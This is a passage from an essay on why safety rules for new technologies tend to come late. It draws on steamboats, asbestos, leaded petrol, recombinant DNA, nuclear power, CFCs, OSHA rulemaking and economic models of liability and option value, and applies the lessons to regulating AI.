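Congress had no existing safety rules for steamboats when their boilers began to explode. By one historian's estimate, boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states copied it, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to journeys within one state. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, says that owners objected to federal regulation, experts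 disagreed about why boilers burst, and many congressmen doubted that the Constitution let them interfere.

Congress therefore began by paying for research. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury funded the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, and its researchers blew several up in a quarry. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, recount that the experiments disproved some popular theories, such as the belief that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But Congress did not legislate until after another disaster killed 151 people on the *Moselle* in April 1838. The Act it passed within months was weak. Inspectors had no criteria to apply, and their only income was the five dollars that the owner paid for each inspection.

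*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 700 deaths in seven explosions during the eight months before the second Act. That total must include boats elsewhere, because Langlois and colleagues' figures imply fewer than 400 deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined. This time the U.S. Congress let inspectors withhold a boat's licence and required them to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

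Langlois and colleagues assessed the two laws by comparing the number of explosions with the distance that passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers. The rate was falling before either law had much chance to work, from about 2 explosions per 100 million person-miles in the mid-1830s to under 1 around 1850, as builders and engineers slowly improved their machines. The 1838 Act, passed 14 years after the *Aetna* explosion, had no measurable effect. In the eight years after the 1852 Act, which came 28 years after the explosion, the rate averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. Better pumps, which kept boilers full while a boat stood at the dock, had spread shortly before 1852 and may explain part of the difference. But when the researchers tried other dates for the change, 1852 gave the clearest result.

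### A century of asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume study of hazards that governments tackled late, opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under the microscope. Officials ignored her report without disputing it, according to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the same study. In 1906 Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a government inquiry about a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started. Nobody checked the claim. Murray added that the disease should become rarer because factories now took more care over dust.

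People repeated Murray's reassurance for most of the century, and nobody could disprove it at the time. Lung cancer from asbestos usually appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. If a doctor in 1950 finds cancer in workers who started in 1925, the company can truthfully reply that its factory is far cleaner now. Nobody will know whether the air of 1950 is safe until about 1975, and the company can then give the same reply.

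Healthy old workers also made the factories look safer than they were, because those who fell ill had left or died. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union safety adviser, workers told him about the retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party.

The first proper survey of asbestos workers, which two government inspectors published in 1930, found lung scarring in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job. This was probably an underestimate, because the survey left out anyone who had quit through illness. Britain issued the world's first asbestos dust rules the following year, but they covered only some manufacturing processes, ignored the people who installed asbestos, and led to two prosecutions in 37 years. In 1955 Richard Doll found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-serving workers at one company, whose directors tried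 to stop him publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked mesothelioma to asbestos, and it emerged that a few months' exposure could cause it. Britain did not adopt a complete ban until 1998.

By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and the number was rising. A study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 rather than 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims in the Netherlands. Greenpeace is not a neutral client, but because death comes 40 years after exposure, the true figure is bound to be large. Old buildings are still full of asbestos, so its replacement is also incomplete.

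### Leaded petrol and the conference of 1925

Asbestos killed workers for decades before most governments paid attention. American officials looked into leaded petrol almost at once but then did not pursue the matter.

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found in the early 1920s that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In 1922 another chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how, in 1924, a worker at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey began to hallucinate and died within days. Four of his colleagues soon died, as did at least six workers at two other plants. New York State banned sales. In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry and public health experts together in Washington, and the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation,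 suspended sales until a committee of scientists had reported.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the conference that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the public noticed. The committee then spent seven months examining 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It admitted that longer exposure might be harmful and asked the government to fund further research. The government funded none, and for the next forty years the industry paid for studies of its own product.

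In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973 and won the resulting court case in 1976. By the 1970s General Motors also wanted lead removed from petrol, because it ruined the catalytic converters that cars needed to meet new pollution limits. American petrol stations last sold leaded petrol for cars in 1995. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000.

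Needleman was a party to this dispute. His 1979 study linked lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence scores, and the industry attacked him for it. But his account of 1925 doesn't depend on his own research, and the committee put its doubts in writing.

### Biologists and reactors

Fifty years after the Washington conference, biologists held one on recombinant DNA that ended very differently. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. Others raised similar concerns at a meeting in 1973. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments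 that worried them most, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses or giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only scientists who took public money, but companies generally followed them too. Congress debated several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none.

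Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to these experiments, either because the precautions worked or because the danger was small. The danger was probably small, since NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years and no disaster followed. James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter. The biologists showed that people can organise restraint before any harm occurs, though the harm they feared may never have happened anyway.

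Congress regulated civil nuclear power before the United States had any. Reactors were a government monopoly from 1946, and when Congress admitted private companies in 1954, it required them to get a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station started up in 1957. Britain did not pass its licensing Act until 1959, two years after a fire at a military reactor at Windscale spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms.

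These rules came before any harm from nuclear power stations, but radiation had already hurt people. Doctors had reported radiation injuries as early as 1896, as the European Environment Agency notes, and everyone knew about Hiroshima. The early rules were not necessarily strict, either. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and licensing nuclear power. In 1956 it let a company start building a reactor near Detroit despite its own safety advisers' doubts. Part of the reactor's core melted ten years later, though nobody was hurt.

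### The ozone layer

Midgley also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, although nobody had yet measured a clear loss of ozone.

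In 1985 British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted a loss on this scale, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused it. They still disagreed in September 1987, when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research flights over Antarctica that season found strong evidence that chlorine was the cause, but too late to inform the negotiations. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production.

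The Protocol therefore falls between the two groups. Governments signed it after damage to the ozone layer was visible, but before scientists had agreed on the cause and before anyone could identify a person whom CFCs had harmed.

### Why these efforts succeeded

Only a few organisations mattered in each of these cases. NIH controlled much of the money for biology, the Atomic Energy Commission controlled the nuclear fuel, and a small number of chemical companies made CFCs. Each field had experts who knew one another and could agree on advice. Nuclear engineers had the terrifying precedent of Hiroshima, and biologists had a milder one in the discovery of the virus SV40 in batches of polio vaccine. Each field also had substitutes. Biologists could do other experiments in the meantime, power companies could burn coal, and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could hope to sell the replacements.

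This explanation fails for leaded petrol, which had the same advantages. One company sold the additive, and the leading experts met in one room months after workers had died in straitjackets. Mixing alcohol into petrol also stopped knocking, as Midgley had demonstrated in 1921 by driving to an engineers' meeting on a 30% blend. The European Environment Agency lists key decisions made by a few people on behalf of many among the common features of its cases where action came late. When only a few organisations matter, they can agree not to hold back as easily as they can agree to do so.

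The more likely difference is who had the burden of proof. In 1925 Ethyl was already selling its product and had paid for much of the research. Its critics had to prove that traces of lead in the street did harm, which would have taken decades. In 1975 nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA, and biologists who wanted NIH funding had to accept its conditions. CFCs fit this explanation less well, because they were already a large business. But American producers had lost most of the spray-can market by 1978, and they preferred limits that also bound their foreign rivals. In this respect AI companies are more like Ethyl than like the biologists, since they already sell products and do much of the research on them.

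### The harms that never happened

Rules made after a disaster are easier to remember than rules made before one, because people remember the deaths that prompted them. When a rule prevents a disaster, there is no wreckage, inquiry or memorial, and historians have little reason to write about it.

This can badly distort the record. For example, governments might regulate 50 of 100 dangerous technologies early and prevent disaster in 45 of those cases, while the other 50 technologies all end in disaster before anyone regulates them. Historians would then have 55 disasters to study, and in 50 of them, or 91%, the rules came too late. They might well conclude that governments nearly always act late, even though governments acted early half the time.

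Thalidomide is a rare case in which the prevented harm is visible, because the drug was sold in West Germany and Britain, where no regulator held it back as Frances Kelsey did in the United States. Whether medicines fit premise 1 depends on what counts as a technology. Congress regulated medicines as a whole after a disaster, but since 1938 American law has required evidence of safety for nearly every new drug before it goes on sale. Premise 1 therefore holds if medicines are a single technology, but it is false for thousands of cases if each new drug is a separate one.

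The bias also runs the other way. When no harm follows an early rule, as with recombinant DNA, the absence of harm alone does not show whether the rule prevented a disaster or none was coming. And the European Environment Agency's study, as its title suggests, mostly collects warnings that turned out to be right, so it cannot show how often warnings in general are right.

### What is left of premise 1

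The cases suggest that when a product is already on sale and poses a new kind of danger, the first rules strong enough to control that danger usually come after it has killed people. This claim does not extend to technologies in general. CFCs are a partial exception, and the claim does not cover the biologists and nuclear engineers because they had nothing on the market.

"Years or decades" also needs qualifying. Every law that followed harm came at least two years after the first credible warning, and most came ten or more years after it. Congress acted within two years of the first large harm from the elixir, thalidomide and midair collisions, where anyone could see the victims and investigators could name the cause. Asbestos and leaded petrol harmed far more people, but slowly, and the rules took 25 and 49 years. The delay seems to depend much less on how many people a technology harms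 than on how quickly others can see what harmed them.

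## Why rules come late

Americans had counted their road deaths for decades before the 1966 Act, so slow recognition of harm can't be the only reason that rules come late. The reasons matter to the argument about AI. If agencies are short of staff or slowed by procedure, a government can fix those problems and still wait for harm before it regulates. But faster agencies won't help if nobody can know about a harm in time, and the case for acting early is then much stronger.

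### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, gave the best-known explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which set out the dilemma that the Governor Ducey example illustrated. By the time people know enough about a technology to say what they should change, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car (recounted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). In 1908 engineers could have redesigned it fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted its effects on the air or on oil supplies. Seventy years later people knew about these effects, but the car had become very hard to change.

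The dilemma combines two problems, lack of information and entrenchment, which is Collingridge's word for the way people and other technologies come to depend on an established one. Lack of information delays detection and attribution, while entrenchment delays the decision, compliance and turnover. One problem can be severe even when the other is slight. Once doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects, its maker withdrew it in West Germany within weeks, because patients could take other sedatives and no other technology depended on it. Leaded petrol was much more entrenched. By the time the US government acted against it, carmakers had spent decades designing engines that needed the additive.

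Technologies become entrenched partly because people have already spent money on them. A company choosing between two designs for a factory might pay an extra $5 million for the cleaner one. Once it has built the dirtier one for $100 million, achieving the same reduction in pollution may mean rebuilding the factory. Users also become dependent on the technology. A family that has bought a house 20 miles from the nearest railway, for example, cannot easily give up its car. By this stage the technology also has political support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes regulators trying to catch up with products that already have economic and political interests committed to their expansion.

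Expert opinion can become entrenched as well. Collingridge worried about fields dominated by a few experts. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe was also medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, where they would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it at little cost. He distrusted technologies that take years to build, come in very large units, and need a lot of capital and special infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle. Many small units usually cost more to run than a few large ones, but he thought the chance to change course was worth the extra cost.

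Croy objects that this advice requires knowledge that Collingridge says nobody has. Flexibility costs money, and a developer cannot decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy therefore recommends only that some of the options under development should be easy to correct. He is right that Collingridge cannot say how much to spend. But an engineer knows from the start that a reactor will take years to build and be very expensive to replace, so Collingridge's warning signs are useful even to people who cannot predict the harm.

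People also usually know something about a new technology's risks from the start. Massengill's elixir, for example, was a new product made with a known poison. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new machine may likewise burn a familiar fuel or give off a familiar poison, and that most successes in controlling environmental and safety risks since the 1970s have involved familiar hazards. The article predicts more trouble with harms that work in a newly discovered way, harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and technologies with broad, loosely defined capabilities.

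### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma resembles an older idea. William Ogburn, an American sociologist, introduced the term *cultural lag* in *Social Change* (1922). He thought that tools and machines usually change first, and that customs, institutions and laws adjust later. In one of his examples, factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but the states passed workers' compensation laws only from about 1910. The injuries were widely known, so ignorance of the harm, the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, does not explain the delay.

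The pacing problem is the claim that law is falling further behind technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in a 2011 book that this is happening because technologies are changing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down. The Collingridge dilemma is a different problem, although Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most government control of technology, calls it simply a restatement of the pacing problem. Asbestos shows the difference, because rules came decades late even though the material barely changed in a century. They were delayed because the disease was slow to develop and the industry was powerful.

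The historical cases above do not clearly support Marchant's trend either. After the first warning, governments took about as long to limit CFCs as Congress had taken to regulate steamboats a century and a half earlier. But a few famous cases cannot settle whether the trend is real, and even a constant lag matters more if the technology changes more during it.

In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) apply the pacing problem to AI. They argue that regulators know much less about AI systems than developers do, and that a system's risk changes with its use. A chatbot that answers customers' questions may be fairly harmless until somebody uses it for mental health advice. They therefore reject the American judge Frank Easterbrook's 1996 view that general legal principles can handle new technology without special laws.

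Their main example, ChatGPT, partly supports Easterbrook. Italy's privacy regulator blocked it about four months after its release in late 2022, using a general data-protection law that was already in force. Currie and colleagues also cite the EU's AI Act as a reaction to generative AI, although the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT.

Critics object more broadly that any talk of law lagging behind technology suggests technological determinism, the view that inventions follow their own logic and society can only adapt to them. Genus and Stirling note that some readers found this fault in Collingridge, who replied that a technology's story obviously included its social and institutional side. Law often shapes a technology from the beginning. In 1957, for example, Congress capped the damages nuclear operators would have to pay after an accident, because private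 companies were reluctant to build reactors without a cap. Law can also weaken the hold of an entrenched technology, as American exhaust limits did when they turned General Motors against leaded petrol.

These critics are right that the length of the lag is not fixed. But their examples do not remove Collingridge's difficulty, because a legislature can shape a technology early and still not know what to aim for.

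### Concentrated costs and focusing events

Even when everyone knows about a harm, the people who would pay to prevent it are usually better organised than the people who would benefit. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20 million each and save 100 million people $3 each. Its total benefit would be three times its cost, but each company would readily hire lobbyists to stop it, while few people would write to Congress to save $3. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). New technologies make it worse because their benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while their harms are often delayed and spread across the public.

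The delay usually ends. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, supporters of environmental controls tend to fail in their first one or two attempts and succeed later. As the industry grows, its harm becomes harder to dismiss, and engineers show that reducing it is affordable. This is reassuring only if the damage done in the meantime can be reversed.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, argued in 1980 that rules with concentrated costs and scattered benefits need a champion such as Ralph Nader, who can turn a scandal or a crisis into public anger. Other political scientists call a disaster that pushes a problem up the government's agenda a *focusing event*. John Kingdon wrote in 1984 that officials, researchers and campaigners often have a proposal ready long before anybody wants it, and a crisis gives them a chance to push it. The drug law of 1938, which Congress had left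 unfinished for five years, fits this account, as does the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Act within a year and a half.

Not every disaster has this effect. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how American politicians responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, and he attributed this to the seismologists and engineers who were ready to press for it. Hurricane prevention had no comparable group of advocates, and after hurricanes politicians talked mainly about relief.

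A disaster is therefore most likely to shorten the decision stage when its victims are harmed at about the same time, as happened with the elixir but not with asbestos, and when someone already has a plan for regulation.

### More than seven years for a workplace standard

After Congress passes a law, an agency usually has to write the detailed rules. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court.

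The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took to issue 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010 (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). The average time from the first public notice to the final rule was seven years and nine months. The quickest standard took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years. If anything, the average is too low, because it leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished. For example, OSHA had been working on a silica dust rule since 1997 and did not issue it until 2016.

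OSHA took about 54 months, more than half of the average total, to publish a proposal. The agency has to show that workers face a significant risk and that employers in each affected industry are able to reduce it and can afford to. It also has to compare the rule's costs with its benefits. Consulting small businesses adds about eight months, and getting White House approval for a survey of employers takes at least a year.

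Courts add to this work by requiring stronger evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not shown that existing exposures posed a significant risk. OSHA took seven years to issue a replacement.

Courts have blocked many of OSHA's attempts to regulate faster. The 15-month standard, the fastest in the GAO's sample, set limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but courts suspended or overturned all or part of five of the nine it issued between 1971 and 1983. The last of the nine lowered the limit for asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the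 estimate too uncertain to prove a grave danger. OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Supreme Court blocked its rule on vaccination and testing at large employers.

Some of the delay came from changing priorities. OSHA gets a new head about every three years, and the new head often wants different rules. In the late 1990s, OSHA assigned nearly 50 of its standards staff to an ergonomics rule, instead of the usual five, and neglected other standards. Congress then cancelled the rule. OSHA took 55 months on average for the nine of 58 standards that had a timetable set by Congress or a court, roughly half as long as for the rest. This difference probably overstates the effect of deadlines, because Congress also excused OSHA from some procedures in at least three of these cases and may have set deadlines mainly for hazards that experts already understood.

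OSHA is an extreme case of slow rulemaking. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, and that the GAO official who presented the study could not always tell why. The EPA has had an easier task with at least hazardous air pollutants, because Congress listed 187 of them and told the agency to control their sources without first having to prove that each was dangerous.

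### Has rule-making ossified?

Many legal scholars think that federal rule-making as a whole has become "ossified", or rigid and slow. McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that rule-making involved so many procedures, required analyses and outside reviews that agencies were looking for ways around it. Mashaw and Harfst's account of NHTSA's retreat from writing standards to ordering recalls fits this argument.

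In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) checked the claim against the records of the Interior Department, whose agencies manage federal land and wildlife, among other things. They compared rules from 1950 to 1975 with rules from 1976 to 1990, after ossification had supposedly set in. They found that the department issued 2,718 rules over the whole period and took only slightly longer in the later years, according to Pierce (2012), who disputes the results in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. The department completed most rules within a year of proposing them, and the vast majority within two.

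Other studies support the Yackees' conclusion. An article in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, cites a study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. It also cites a study of 71 cases in which courts sent rules back, which found that agencies could still generally achieve their goals. The Yackees' own earlier article, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), found signs that procedural requirements speed rules up, although this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. They have since surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies for *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), and the answers suggest that these agencies issue plenty of rules, though officials may not be the best judges of their own speed.

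Pierce replies that the Yackees counted the wrong rules. He agrees that agencies quickly issue most rules, which are uncontroversial, but says ossification affects the hundred or so each year that have large economic effects. He also objects that the Yackees measured time only from the department's published proposal. Much of the work comes earlier, because courts reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules found that the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and one and a half years finishing the rule. Finally, he thinks comparing the periods is uninformative, because courts had already burdened agencies before 1976 and the Supreme Court lifted some of the burden in 1973 and 1978.

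He goes too far in using the EPA figures to suggest that most of the Interior Department's rules took up to six or eight years in total. Most were finished within a year of the proposal, which implies a total of under four years even at the EPA's ratio, and he says himself that routine rules need much less preparation. But he is right to focus on controversial rules, because a rule for a dangerous and profitable new technology will almost certainly be controversial. The speed of routine rules is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take.

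The GAO's figures on significant rules support Pierce on how long such rules take, but they do not show the process getting steadily slower. OSHA's standards took 70 months on average in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. The agency finished ten standards in the 2000s, down from 23 in the 1990s, which could reflect either ossification or political leaders who did not want new rules. Pierce admits that nobody had yet timed a large sample of major rules from start to finish.

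By contrast, he notes, the steamboat inspectors of 1852 could make rules about boilers and revoke licences without court review. Within five years they had taken the steps needed to reduce explosions. But Congress gave them this power 28 years after the *Aetna* exploded, so even an agency that acted instantly would have removed only a small part of the lag.

### Delays that a government could cut

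Better-run agencies could save some time. OSHA officials thought sharing risk assessments with the government's workplace research institute would save several months on a standard. More staff, simpler consultation and firm deadlines might save years on the slowest standards. But the rules may be worse, because employers and workers would have less chance to point out mistakes.

A government can also impose a general duty in advance, so that an agency can act without waiting for a specific rule. American employers must keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards. OSHA used this duty to penalise Walmart after a crowd of shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008, even though the agency had no standard on crowds. But OSHA has to show that the industry already recognises a hazard, so the duty is weakest against new ones.

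None of this does much to reduce entrenchment. An agency with twice the staff still faces factories, customers and lobbyists, though it may face fewer of them because it acts sooner.

More money and effort can also reduce ignorance, if spent early enough. Britain issued its asbestos rules 33 years after Lucy Deane's warning but only a year after the survey of 1930. Faster rule-making would therefore have saved little time, but an earlier survey might have saved decades. An official could have investigated Montague Murray's patient and the patient's nine dead workmates in 1906.

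But no survey in 1906 could have found the mesotheliomas of people who had started working with asbestos in 1900, because that cancer takes decades to appear. Even a government with unlimited staff, no procedures and no lobbyists would have had to either wait until about 1940 to count the cases or restrict asbestos without that evidence.

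## When waiting for harm is reasonable

Governments wait for harm with most new products, and usually nothing terrible follows. A new folding chair may pinch a few fingers before its maker redesigns it, and an agency that tested every chair in advance would waste a lot of money. Waiting works in such cases because the harm is limited, traceable and correctable (premise 2). Since the 1970s, economists have studied when waiting is reasonable, mostly without AI in mind. Their results also help show when an early rule is worth its cost, which bears on premise 5.

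### Paying for harm or preventing it

Even without safety rules, courts can make companies pay for the injuries they cause, which gives companies a reason to prevent them. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984), an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice between liability and safety regulation should depend on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

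*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) compares the two approaches mathematically. A company spends x on care, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is smallest. A regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard that suits the average company. Safe companies then spend too much on care, and dangerous ones spend too little. A company that faces only liability knows its own h, but it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the value of the company's assets. It therefore takes too little care if victims may not sue or if the harm could exceed its assets.

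For example, a $2 million precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5% prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a company should buy it. But a company with assets of $200 million cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $1 million on average and it won't buy it. Nor will a company with $700 million if its victims have only an even chance of finding out who hurt them.

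A large carmaker does fairly well on these tests. It knows its own designs better than any official does. A crash usually injures a few people, and the company can afford to compensate them. The victims know what car they were in, and their lawyers can examine the wreck. Even so, American courts were slow to use this power. A federal appeals court first accepted in 1968, two years after Congress passed the safety Act, that a carmaker could owe damages for a design that made a crash worse. Thousands of separate lawsuits are also expensive. And a supplier that puts the same defect in millions of cars can go bankrupt, as Takata did in 2017 over its airbags.

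The developer of a frontier model also knows more about its product than officials do, which favours liability. But it may know less than an intelligence agency about who is trying to misuse it, and under Shavell's model, regulation is better when officials know of a danger that companies underestimate. A bigger problem for liability is the developer's ability to pay. It could compensate a business that its model had hacked, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Once the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns, further harm adds nothing to its incentive to be careful. The developer may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can show that its model was involved, as in Musk's story about the airliner.

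Liability has a built-in advantage over regulation in administrative cost. Shavell points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a court examines a company's conduct only if harm occurs, whereas an inspector also has to check companies that never hurt anyone. This saves a lot when there are a million drivers to check, but much less when there are only a handful of frontier developers.

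These tests favour liability for the ordinary harms of AI and regulation for its possible disasters. A government can have both, and Shavell found that it usually should. If companies are also liable, regulators can set a lower standard, because the more dangerous companies have their own reason to exceed it. But if liability is weak enough, no company does more than the rule requires, so the rule has to provide all the protection. Congress moved nuclear power closer to this situation by capping the damages operators might owe, and so made licensing more important.

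### Keeping options open

Shavell's model treats all harm as a sum of money and ignores timing, so it cannot account for irreversible damage. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher addressed such damage in a 1974 article on environmental preservation. They found that a decision that rules out other choices has a hidden drawback if better information is coming. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year.

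Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million but would flood a valley. The valley is worth either $60 million or $120 million, with equal chances, depending on what botanists find there. On average it is worth $90 million, so the dam looks better by $10 million. But if the botanists will finish their survey next year, a government that waits can build the dam if the valley is worth $60 million and keep the valley if it is worth $120 million. The average value of waiting is then $110 million, which is $10 million more than building now, minus whatever a year without the dam costs. Economists call this gain an *option value*. It would disappear if engineers could restore a flooded valley for free, or if nobody was going to survey it.

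Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pointed out in 2000 that regulation can be irreversible too. A power company that installs filters to comply with a rule cannot get its money back if scientists later find that the smoke was harmless. Option value can therefore count for or against an early rule, depending on which mistake is harder to undo. This objection is more serious for a pause in AI development than for a duty to report, because a pause could delay medical treatments, and ending it would not help patients who had already died waiting. The objection is also stronger if, as Musk complained, governments rarely repeal their rules.

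*Radical Optionality*, an online essay on regulating AI, recommends that governments build up their ability to govern it now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. This makes economic sense because expert staff cost little by comparison and would be useful under almost any later rule, though they protect nobody if the government never lets them act.

### A technology that is probably safe

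Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each period that people use it, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it also does harm H in each period of use.

The government might let people use the technology straight away. If it is dangerous, this becomes obvious by the end of the first period and the government bans it. The first period is then worth 10 − 0.1H on average. The second is worth 9, because people get 10 if the technology is safe, which is 90% likely, and nothing if it is not. The total is 19 − 0.1H.

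Or the government might hold the technology back for one period while engineers run a perfect test. Nobody gains anything in the first period, and the second is again worth 9. Using the technology first is better if H is 40 (15 against 9) and worse if H is 200 (−1 against 9). The two policies are worth the same when H is 100. Premise 5's inequality also changes direction there, since 0.1 × 100 equals the 10 that people lose by waiting.

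| Policy | H = 40 | H = 100 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use first, ban if dangerous | 15 | 9 | −1 |
| Hold back for a perfect test | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hold back for a test that catches half of dangerous cases | 7.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Use in both periods, with no ban | 12 | 0 | −20 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The technology is probably safe in every column, so that is not a reason to use it first. The size of the harm also matters.

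The value of holding back also depends heavily on how well the test works. If engineers catch only half of the dangerous cases and H is 200, they miss the danger 5% of the time, with a net loss of 190 each time. The expected loss slightly outweighs the gain from the safe cases, so delay is worth −0.5. That is barely better than using the technology first and worse than never using it. Holding back is better than never using the technology only if the test catches more than about 53% of dangerous cases. People who propose a delay therefore need to say who will test what in the meantime.

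The row with no ban covers a danger that nobody notices, as with asbestos for many years, and a danger that everyone notices but nobody can stop. In either case, a perfect test is worth waiting for once H passes 55, rather than 100. The example supports premise 2 because using the technology first is the better policy when harm is small and people can recognise and stop it quickly.

### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

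Technologies usually spread gradually, so governments can also influence the pace. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) tried to calculate how fast a technology like generative AI should spread.

In one economic model, many industries can each use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Some industries cannot switch back. Secondary schools, for example, may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

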